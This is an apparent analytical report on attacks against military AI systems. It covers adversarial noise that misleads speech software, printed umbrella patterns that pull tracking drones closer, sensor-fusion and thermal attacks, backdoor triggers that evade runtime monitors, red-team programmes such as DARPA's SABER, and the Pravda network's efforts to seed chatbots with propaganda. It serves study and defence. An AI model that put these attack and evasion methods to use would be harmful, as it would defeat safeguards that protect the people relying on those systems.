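In the speech experiments, the enemy wanted its own listeners to understand a message that the other side's software would fail to process. The sophisticated method, from Carlini and Wagner, adds faint noise designed to make transcription software write down a different sentence. Zhang and colleagues recorded "we plan on retreating" and altered it so that the software transcribed "continue forward", though people could not hear the difference. The noise took about a minute to compute for each second of sound, but the attacker needed full knowledge of the software.

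They then tested speaker-identification software on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. It named the right speaker 82% of the time on ordinary recordings and 70% after the sophisticated attack. Accuracy was 75% when they lowered the volume and 56% when they added static. The most effective method, which they call the "slow" attack, lowered the sampling rate (the number of measurements of the sound per second) and reduced accuracy to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners did not notice, reduced accuracy significantly.

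The comparison was not quite fair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to mislead transcription, not speaker identification. The crude methods are also easier to counter. A defender can train the software on recordings at several sampling rates or convert every recording to the lowest one. When the researchers plotted statistical features of the recordings, the slowed, quiet and noisy ones formed distinct groups, while those altered by the sophisticated attack were much harder to pick out.

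Sending the clips through a small radio transmitter added so much static that the software could not transcribe even the unaltered ones. This suggests that ordinary radio noise may already keep such software from transcribing a conversation, but it does not show that radio defeats the attack in particular. A newer attack, FAKEBOB, succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests over the air without access to the model's parameters, but mostly with a speaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room.

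### When several sensors disagree

A printed patch does not affect radar, and neither a patch nor a reflector disguises a voice. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensor fusion, which combines readings from several kinds of sensor. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. If an enemy has a separate attack for each of three sensors, and each attack independently works 80% of the time, a system that reports a target whenever any sensor detects it will miss the enemy 51% of the time. A system that takes a majority vote will miss the enemy 90% of the time, because only two sensors need to be fooled. That is worse for the defender than using one sensor. But a system that reports every detection also passes on every sensor's false alarms.

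A fatal accident shows how sensor fusion can fail even without an enemy. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues, citing the US accident investigators, report that the camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and whenever it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

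Two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fusion system should keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new reading to that model. A military system without such a model would be easier to attack, since an enemy would only have to make the classification keep changing.

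They also wrote that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor at a time, but this was already out of date. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and colleagues had used 3D-printed objects in 2021 to fool a self-driving system's camera and lidar together, and every fused detector they tested missed the objects. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues used false laser returns to compromise all eight perception programs they tested, some of which combined lidar with a camera. In 2024, Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar.

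An attacker may not need to interfere with every sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data. Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates, despite the radar data. The paper recommends continually estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other and relying less on any that seems to be failing.

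These results concern cars, which carry their sensors together and usually merge the readings inside one model. Zhang and colleagues imagined a force that runs a separate detector on each kind of data and compares the results afterwards. That arrangement should be harder to defeat, because no printed object can both fool a camera and disguise a voice on the radio. However, none of these studies tested it against a coordinated attack, and it would still need a better rule than a majority vote for combining the results.

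### The race to adapt

Zhang and colleagues compare counter-AI to the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept developing new radio and radar systems and devices to defeat them. Any advantage was temporary, and success depended on how fast a side noticed that the enemy had defeated one of its systems, withdrew it and sent out a replacement.

They estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, how long the same steps would take for AI. Developing a software fix, a countermeasure or new tactics would take days to weeks. Sending out the software would then take hours, while training people would take weeks. They give no figure for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck, how often people check the system's output and whether statistical alarms exist.

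The missing figure may matter most, because a successful hiding attack leaves nothing on the screen and so gives operators no obvious reason to look for a fault. Once they do find the attack, Zhang and colleagues say, retraining the model against that example is often trivial, and their radar experiment supports this. But retraining may not stop variants of the attack. The Go programs described earlier were trained against a known attack and still lost to variants of it.

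How fast the attacker can adapt depends on what it has to build. An army could hardly repaint a pattern the size of a football field every few days, but replacing one that fits on an umbrella would be much easier.

### Umbrellas against tracking drones

For *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) had an online printing service make umbrellas with a pattern that tricks drones into flying too close to the person they are following. Such a drone draws a box around its target in each video frame and moves to keep the box at its original size. The pattern makes the drone's tracking program draw the box around only a small part of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means that the target has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

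If the drone starts at distance d₀, it should stop at d = λ × r × d₀, where λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's and r is the new box's size divided by the umbrella's. With an umbrella 0.6 times as tall as the person and a box covering half the umbrella's height, a drone that starts 12 metres away would stop at 3.6 metres. Some of the patterns contain progressively smaller shapes, so the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

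In the first physical trials, the attackers knew the tracking program, and a person carried the drone forward by hand, following the program's output. Every run ended within the nine-metre range of a net gun, but some also began within it, since starting distances varied from six to 12 metres. Coming within half a metre is a better test. Only the patterns with ever smaller shapes brought the drone that close, and they did so in every run.

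The trials on commercial drones are more informative, because the drones were actually flying and the attackers did not know their software. Three models made ten flights each. The umbrella drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres in 60% of flights and to within 6 metres in 30%, but never made it crash. Two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one umbrella worked on all three models, and its pattern looked like a standing person. In digital tests, the patterns that had brought the hand-carried drone closest worked poorly against other tracking programs.

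Ordinary checks may not stop such an attack. One published defence looks for boxes that behave unlike a pedestrian. In digital tests it raised an alarm on 61% of the basic attacks, but on only 3% after Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to get past it. Another defence, which checks the target's posture, raised false alarms 66% of the time when the person opened a plain umbrella.

The military value of this attack is limited. It works at tens of metres at most, against drones that follow people using a camera alone. It also draws the drone closer, which would endanger a person followed by one carrying explosives. Still, ten flights with each of three products are direct evidence that a printed pattern can control an unfamiliar system in the open air, which the desert trial could not show.

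### Patterns made of heat

Many military sensors detect heat, and printed colours are little use against them. *Thermal Topology Collapse* explains that a thermal camera records the radiation an object gives off, not the light it reflects, so attackers cannot simply reproduce a colour pattern with hot or cold materials. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists devices that researchers have built instead, including a board of small light bulbs and clothing with patches of insulation.

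Such patterns work less well outdoors, where heat spreads and blurs their edges and temperatures drift. *AdvDyn* (2026) tries to solve this with a panel of 24 small devices whose emissivity (how readily a surface gives off heat radiation) changes with an electric signal while their temperature stays the same. The wearer can switch patterns as conditions change. This would remove one weakness of a fixed patch, but the panel needs electronics and a power supply, so it compares less favourably with an ordinary insulating sheet.

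### Are crude methods cheaper and better?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects from AI pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, and that other methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Only their speech experiment tested both kinds of method on the same task. In the desert they did not film the Jeep under a net or a sheet, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller comparison with simple camouflage and decoys was still needed. For vehicles, the conclusion is therefore a reasonable judgement based on how badly the patches performed.

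Digital results from *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* give it some support. Average precision on the side street fell from 56% to 20% when a random pattern covered part of each car's roof, and to 6% with an optimised pattern. The random pattern, which required no knowledge of the model, was enough to cause most of the drop.

In digital tests, an umbrella printed with a plain photograph of the tracked person scored 36% and the best patterns scored 54%, on a measure that averages success over strict and lenient definitions. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph scored 13% and the patterns 34%. But the results for commercial drones don't include an umbrella with a photograph. The one pattern that worked on them resembled a person, so a cruder picture might have worked too.

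The later trials weaken the claim that physical attacks are impractical, at least at short range and against systems that rely on one camera. They do much less to weaken the view that crude methods are usually better for hiding a vehicle from aircraft. A net or a sheet can also hide the vehicle from a human analyst, and using one requires no information about the enemy's software. An optimised pattern may be better where the attacker must not look suspicious. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, only about 6% found the umbrella's pattern suspicious.

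Decoys could lead to a different answer. Zhang and colleagues tested only hiding, although their digital patches were very good at producing false detections of vehicles. An enemy could use such patches to occupy the analysts who have to confirm each detection, or to make them stop trusting the system. A dummy vehicle is a cruder alternative that also fools people, but it is bulkier than a roll of printed paper. Filming both from the same aircraft and measuring how much of the analysts' time each one wasted would show which is worth the money.

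## Military test programmes and red teams

The RAND trials tested a few attacks on experimental detectors. Before buying a detector, an armed force needs to know how often the detector will fail in service, including when an enemy is trying to make it fail.

A military usually finds out in stages whether a new system works, and every stage is harder when the system depends on a machine-learning model. Officials first write down what the system must do, such as detect nine out of ten armoured vehicles at a given range. In developmental testing, engineers check the system against those requirements while they are still building it. In operational testing, the soldiers or pilots who will use it try it in realistic conditions, often with other troops playing the enemy. Officials then decide whether to field it.

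### Why models are hard to certify

Nobody can write a complete specification for a tank detector, because no formula describes every picture of a tank. Engineers instead test it on labelled pictures kept out of training, so their choice of pictures largely decides what the test measures. The right standard also depends on the mission. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of how the US Air Force should test AI, gives the example of a targeting system that needs high precision, so that few of its detections are wrong. A surveillance system may need high recall, so that it misses few vehicles. A detector tuned for surveillance could pass its tests and still be unsafe for choosing targets.

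A model's behaviour also changes with the data it receives. A model trained without pictures from freezing weather will be unreliable in the cold. Performance can decline slowly as the landscape changes or dirt builds up on a sensor, and even an update to the sensor's software can alter the pictures enough to affect performance. The National Academies call detecting these shifts a major challenge. Models cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar data, so they may give wrong answers without warning.

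Engineers can retrain the model to deal with such changes, but the earlier test results then apply to a version no longer in use. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* discusses rapid retraining in RACER, a self-driving off-road vehicle programme at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Earlier vehicles of this kind often needed weeks of retraining. If a unit can retrain its vehicle faster than anyone can test it, the unit must either wait or drive an untested version. Keeping the training data on a separate network reduces the risk of poisoning but slows updates.

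Testers have long included jamming and camouflage in trials of conventional weapons. But machine-learning models can fail on inputs that look harmless to people, so testers cannot rely on their own judgement to pick the difficult cases. They know that sand can make a rifle malfunction, but nobody can tell by looking which pattern of stripes will hide a lorry from a particular detector.

### What 300 successful trials show

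Suppose a detector finds the tank in all of 300 trials. If it had a true failure rate of 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures is three divided by the number of trials.

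| Test result | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 trials, no failures | 9.5% |
| 300 trials, no failures | 1.0% |
| 300 trials, one failure | 1.6% |
| 3,000 trials, no failures | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials came from 30 flights, each with ten passes over the same tank, the passes in one flight would tend to succeed or fail together. The effective number of trials would then be closer to 30 than to 300, and the limit closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

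It also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the testers spread their 300 trials evenly over ten combinations of weather and terrain, a detector that fails 5% of the time in snow has a 21% chance of passing all 30 snow trials. If the detector is then used in a country where it always snows, its failure rate will be five times the limit that the testers reported.

An enemy can widen this gap deliberately. If a tenth of its tanks carry a pattern that always hides them, and no tank in the test carried it, the failure rate in war could reach 10.9% (10% from the patterned tanks and up to 0.9% from the rest), even though the testers' arithmetic was correct. The testers could add patterned tanks to the test, but only with patterns their own side had thought of.

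More trials would help little against a deliberate attack. A detector that fails on one ordinary picture in a million has a 99.97% chance of passing 300 trials, and it would probably pass 3,000 as well. An attacker with a copy of the model can use a gradient search to look for a failure directly instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies' committee doubted that much of the academic research applied to military systems. It found that attacks needing unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with the usual military protections. It thought ordinary weaknesses in software and networks might be a larger risk, and called strong cyber defence the first line of protection against most attacks on a model.

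The committee acknowledges that this finding leaves out several attacks. Some are developed on a model that is easier to obtain and then transferred to the target, and others use camouflage to change what the camera sees without touching the network. The finding seems more convincing for a model on a guarded server than for one on a small drone, which may come down behind enemy lines with the model still on board.

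The committee recommended "zero trust" for every Air Force system that uses AI. This approach to network security repeatedly checks the identity of every user, device and program, and gives each access only to what it needs. In 2023, the defence department was applying it only to its general business networks. The committee argued that checking the identity of sensors and other inputs would largely deal with attacks on systems already in use. Such checks could stop an intruder from inserting false pictures, but they would not stop someone from painting a tank to mislead the AI, because the picture would still come from a verified camera.

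The committee called it "intractable" to test a model for every possible backdoor trigger. If the trigger is a sticker with eight rows of eight squares, each black or white, for example, there are 2⁶⁴ possible stickers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that tested a million stickers every second would need almost 600,000 years to try each one in just one position on one picture.

The committee therefore advised making backdoors hard to plant and adding a monitor that checks the system's performance while it runs. Testers can plant a backdoor, trigger it and see whether the monitor detects it. But the committee proposed such monitors for attacks that degrade overall performance. If a trigger makes a detector miss one tank in an otherwise empty field, the monitor may have nothing unusual to detect.

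The committee found that defences built for known attacks are not effective against novel ones. The thirteen published defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated support this, as do the Go programs that lost to variants of an attack they had trained against. But the finding is slightly too sweeping, since training on random noise also helped the side-street detector resist optimised patches. Training can protect against some unfamiliar attacks, but testers cannot tell from the training which ones.

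The committee also found that researchers do not understand how much performance a defender must sacrifice for robustness, even on standard image datasets, and that these datasets differ too much from operational conditions to simulate a real attack. It recommended that the Air Force fund research under operational conditions, using attacks the defenders have not seen before.

The committee saw some promise in certified defences against patches. These guarantee that a classifier's answer will stay the same whatever an attacker does inside a region of limited size, so they suit painted patterns better than certificates that cover only faint changes do. The guarantee does not cover larger patches, which an enemy could use. The committee quotes work by Salman and colleagues that reduced the loss of speed and accuracy these defences cause.

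Another suggestion was to consider "battle reserve" models, presumably kept out of everyday use so that an enemy cannot study them. But in RAND's experiment with spare models, attacks transferred easily between models trained on different parts of the same data. A reserve model would probably need different training data or a different sensor to be much safer. Its crews would also have less experience of how it fails.

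The committee's last finding was that researchers have not worked out how attacks affect people and AI working together. A test of the model alone leaves out the operator, who might catch the model's mistake or might believe a false detection because the system has usually been right.

### Comparing red teams with statistical tests

A statistical test estimates how often a system fails in conditions the testers chose, while a red team looks for conditions in which the system fails. If the team uses a pattern to hide a tank from a detector even once, and the detector finds the tank again when they remove the pattern, they have good evidence of a weakness that 300 ordinary trials might never reveal.

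When a red team finds nothing, the system may be secure, or the team may have lacked time, skill or the right idea. Testers cannot conclude from 300 failed attacks that an enemy's chance of success is at most 1%, because the attacks are not a random sample of everything an enemy might try. A system may also resist one attacker and fail against a stronger one, as Gemini 4 Argon did in the prompt-injection tests.

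A successful red-team attack also does not show how often an enemy would succeed. Testers can estimate part of this by repeating the attack. If a pattern hides a tank from the detector in 30 of 50 independent trials, its true success rate in those conditions is probably between about 45% and 74%. The developers can then retrain the detector and repeat the trials, but a better score would show only that they had dealt with that pattern. For this reason, the National Academies recommended a close relationship between red teams, which supply the threats, and testers, who measure how well the system performs against them.

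A red team's access to the system affects what its result means. If a team with a full copy of the model succeeds and a team that knows almost nothing about it fails, secrecy probably provides much of the system's protection, and the force should plan for what happens when an enemy captures a system.

### SABER's planned field exercises

DARPA's programme for building a red team of this kind is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its web page says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because the military has little ability to check deployed systems for these weaknesses and nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings.

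In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) went further and said that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. He managed the programme and so had an interest in stressing the gap, but he was specific about it. He said the defence department had no adequate tools for such teams and no test range where they could combine physical, cyber and digital attacks. The teams also had no established tactics, and no organisation had proper guidelines for certifying them.

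SABER's red team may attack any part of the chain from the battlefield to the model's answer. It can alter the surroundings to poison future training data, interfere with a sensor, break into a database or place a patch where the system will see it. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model itself. But the attack has to make the AI fail. Hacking a sensor to corrupt its pictures counts, but DARPA is not interested in cyber attacks on the system's command-and-control network.

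The programme has two exercises, both with systems that already exist.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a goal | Carry out a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Cameras, possibly with thermal sensors |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Make the mission fail |
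| Approach | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

Testing both systems is useful because they pose different problems for an attacker, who can guess which track the vehicle will take and put an object beside it, but may have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. The drone has fewer sensors, but its approach is harder to predict. Bastian expects tactics that work in both exercises to apply to new battlefield systems. Two systems seem like limited evidence for that, particularly since the attacks described earlier often worked much less well on an unfamiliar model.

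Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment will take at least seven days. The red team will work with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The FAQ does not define "hidden-box", but the term appears in an answer to a question about having "no box", so the team probably cannot even send the model inputs and read its outputs. Comparing the four levels of access on the same vehicle should show how much secrecy protects a model, an effect RAND could test only on a small classifier.

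DARPA's plan deals with several weaknesses of earlier experiments. The red team has to consider all the sensors together. DARPA will also measure the effect on a person supervising the system, try attacks that are hard to notice, and test whether poisoned data reaches the model. But the developers will not interact with the red team during the exercises, so they will not adapt as an enemy would. The systems will probably operate individually. DARPA has excluded language models and work on defences, although the developers will hear what the red team found.

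DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1/(θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the normalised time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights θ add up to one. A red team scores higher if its attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P = 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5, R is 2. By the third experiment, DARPA wants R to be 20% above its starting level, or 2.4. The team could achieve this by cutting T to 0.25 without slowing the vehicle any further. Quick preparation is valuable in war, but a rise in R alone would not show that the attacks had become more damaging. The rise might also reflect the team's growing familiarity with one vehicle.

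Another problem is that, for the drone, the presentation puts the mission failure rate into the formula as the measure of performance under attack, so the red team would score lower the more missions it ruined. DARPA presumably means the success rate and would have to correct this before using the score.

Average speed can also be misleading. One bidder named RACER as the ground vehicle in a question, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. According to DARPA, RACER's software had already been through eight experiments, the last at the Fort Irwin training centre in California. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the vehicle drives more cautiously when something looks unusual, such as an awkwardly parked vehicle or warning cones. An enemy might therefore slow it down by putting out a few cones, without knowing anything about the model. If the red team did the same, it would score a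 success even though the vehicle was behaving as its designers intended. The military would still want to know about this weakness, but retraining the model to resist adversarial patterns would not fix it.

SABER's experiments are also short, which makes them better suited to finding serious weaknesses than to showing that a system has none. If the red team managed ten runs a day for seven days and divided them evenly among the four levels of access, each level would get about 17. If an attack failed in all 17, its true success rate could still be as high as 16%.

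The work is still at an early stage. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract, which HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives the programme's length as 24 months. If the programme began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

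Neither announcement includes test results. The public may see few even after the exercises end, because the programme is secret and DARPA must approve anything its contractors want to publish. The US military may therefore learn a good deal about its own systems from SABER while outsiders get little evidence. SABER could also help the military attack other countries' systems, since DARPA said that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were within the programme's scope.

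### Who does the testing, and under what rules

American policy already requires testers to consider enemy action. The defence department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's test office, responsible for evaluating the weapons under that office's oversight. These weapons must have met standards for rigorous testing "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The evidence should give sufficient confidence that the department has minimised the probability and consequences of failures.

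The clause sets no acceptable failure rate or number of trials, so it leaves open whether 30 successful trials are enough or 3,000 are needed. It also does not specify how skilled the mock enemy should be or how much it should know about the model. A weak red team could therefore satisfy the wording as easily as a strong one, although some flexibility makes sense because a supply vehicle and a missile need different standards. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weapon was tested by a weak red team or a strong one.

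Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also calls for clear feedback to operators on the system's status. This feedback helps when a sensor breaks but may not help when an enemy deceives the model, because every component is still working and the status display may look normal.

Software that only recommends targets may fall outside a policy written for weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, the policy's testing clause could extend to software used only at a headquarters.

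The 2023 clause remains in force but may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions.

The memorandum calls for both removing barriers to rapid deployment and making AI reliable and robust, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). Those aims can conflict when each new version needs hundreds of trials. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if its revision shortened testing. Faster testing need not be worse, since automated tests can run thousands of pictures through a model overnight. But field trials and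 red teams, which are the most likely to reveal a physical attack, are much harder to speed up.

Responsibility for the tests is also shifting. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan, ordered on 30 September 2026, to create a command for autonomous warfare. An office for unmanned systems would oversee development testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The task force would know the conditions in which troops will use the systems, and its people would suffer if the systems failed. But it would also be under pressure to deploy them, which is a reason to have someone else judge the results. A Senate bill would give a similar new command authority over its own operational tests, although Congress may not adopt it.

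The Pentagon may not always monitor AI systems after deployment, which makes testing them beforehand more important. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ, an American public radio station, reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. That is partly reassuring, because it means those teams were looking for risks. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring.

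Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, the department would be unlikely to notice if a system that had passed its tests no longer performed as it had in testing. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent all 300, but staffing figures also suggest that the department has been slow to put the principles into practice. The division that helps teach its staff about them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

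## Reports from wars and exercises

A field test shows how a system performs against the enemy its testers imagined. A real enemy may act in ways they did not expect, so a confirmed case from a war would be valuable evidence. The value of a reported case depends on whether the source was in a position to know, whether the target was really an AI system, and whether anyone confirmed the effect. Of the six reported attacks in the table, only the Marines' tricks meet all three conditions, and those come from an exercise.

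| Reported attack | Source | Was an AI system the target? | Did anyone confirm the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Marines hide from a robot's detector | DARPA official, retold in a book | Yes | Yes, in an exercise |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Satellite pictures | Possibly | No |
| Paint on Russian warships and airfields | Photographs and satellite pictures | Possibly | No |
| Decoys against drones in Ukraine | Press reports | Usually unclear | No |
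| Pravda network's propaganda for chatbots | Two groups of researchers | Yes, according to the researchers | Partly |
| Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres | Amazon and satellite pictures | Unclear | Damage yes, effect on military AI no |

### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA's Squad X programme developed a detector to warn a squad when people approach it in a city. The Task & Purpose article *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story of a test of the detector from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre heard the story from Phil Root of DARPA. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot that carried it without being detected.

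According to Business Insider, a robot standing in the middle of a traffic circle failed to detect any of eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a small fir tree in front of him. The robot's detector had learned to recognise people walking, and none of the Marines looked like that.

Root had little reason to invent a failure of his own agency's technology, which makes the story more credible. But there were only eight attempts. Even if they were independent, the detector's true chance of spotting a Marine who used such tricks could have been as high as 31%, and the two attempts under the box were hardly independent. The account also gives no figure for how often the detector found Marines who simply walked up to it that day, so nobody can say how much of the failure was due to the tricks.

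The Marines had also supplied the training data, so they knew what it left out, which an enemy would not. However, they found several weaknesses in only a day, without a computer or a copy of the model. A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box, so the tricks would have worked only where nobody was watching the same scene. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about detectors in 2026.

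### Tyres, paint and decoys

A satellite picture from August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. By October 2024, Tu-95s at the Olenya base inside the Arctic Circle had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024). The purpose of the tyres is less certain than their use.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that the tyres were more likely a disguise than protection from explosions, as some observers had thought. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which find their targets at the end of the flight by comparing an infrared picture with stored images. Tyres could break up the outline that the missile uses for matching. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* adds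 that a Russian military channel had appealed for light shelters rather than hardened ones. This suggests a wish to hide aircraft more than to shield them from blast, but the evidence is weak because a light shelter might also stop a small drone.

If the disguise was meant for cruise missiles, it may not have been aimed at a learned model. The simplest image-matching program, which engineers can write by hand, slides a stored picture across the camera's view and calculates how well the two agree at each position. Tyres that defeated such a program would be good camouflage against automation, but they would not show that an army can defeat machine learning.

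The best-known evidence that AI was the target is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, the transcript of a public discussion in September 2024, she calls tyres on an aircraft's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes many vision models fail to recognise the aircraft. She doesn't mention Russia or any weapon that missed in that passage. The War Zone nevertheless reported that the US military had confirmed Russia's purpose, and DroneXL later attached her words to the bombers at Olenya. Although her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse vision models, it is poor evidence of what Russian crews intended.

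It is not known whether the tyres ever saved a bomber. To find out, analysts would have to compare hits on covered and uncovered aircraft attacked with the same weapon, or see footage from the weapon's camera. Russia still used tyres after a year, but this shows only that somebody thought they were worth the small effort.

Moore's main concern was speed. If a force takes six months to retrain its model to recognise aircraft with tyres on them, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Her host at CSIS added that, according to a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine, Russian tactics change every week. Central Command therefore planned to give models from five companies to five groups of its own staff, who would use them without help from the companies' engineers. It wanted users who notice a new disguise to be able to label pictures of it and retrain the model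 themselves. If this worked, it would shorten the slowest part of the cycle, although users can only label a disguise they have recognised.

Russia has used paint in similar ways. Crews blacked out large parts of Black Sea Fleet warships with paint that suppresses infrared radiation, very likely to confuse Storm Shadow's recognition system, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. At Engels-2, Russia painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac beside a real one. A Russian naval base has the outline of a submarine with a false sail (the tower on top of the hull). These outlines might draw a missile away from the real target, but no public evidence shows that they have.

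Both sides in Ukraine also use physical decoys, Ukraine more than Russia. In 2024, The War Zone described AI-driven targeting there as only starting to emerge, so people had probably picked the targets in most of the drone strikes that had hit decoys by then. A destroyed decoy is evidence of counter-AI only if software picked it as a target, which a photograph of the wreck cannot show. Better recognition may even make decoys less useful. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that year that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because modern algorithms would dismiss it unless it also imitated the signature and daily routine of a real aircraft.

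The War Zone points out that radio jamming cannot affect a seeker that finds its target by comparing images. Jamming a pilot's radio link therefore defeats no AI, but it gives a side that loses many drones this way a reason to put recognition software on board. If jamming does lead both armies to do this, there will be more models to attack, and attacking them will be more worthwhile than it was when a person flew every drone.

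### Propaganda written for machines

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social-media accounts. ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a defence conference, describes two pieces of research on it. A study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* found a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites.

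Those citations show that the network has affected real products, but they do not show that it has poisoned any model. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can cite a page published that morning, which played no part in their training. A citation also doesn't prove that the chatbot repeated a falsehood, since it might have cited the page to reject it. To measure the harm, researchers would have to ask the same chatbot the same questions with and without access to the network's pages, and compare the number of false answers. Without that comparison, a single percentage could mislead, because the chatbot may have picked up the same claim elsewhere.

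The military relevance is also indirect. The Pentagon gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, so propaganda that affects public chatbots could reach its analysts too. But an analyst asking about a missile battery needs different facts from a member of the public asking about the causes of the war. Propaganda sites probably have the most influence on subjects few others have written about, which could include a minor battle or an obscure factory. No published case shows the network changing a military decision.

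### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that both were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

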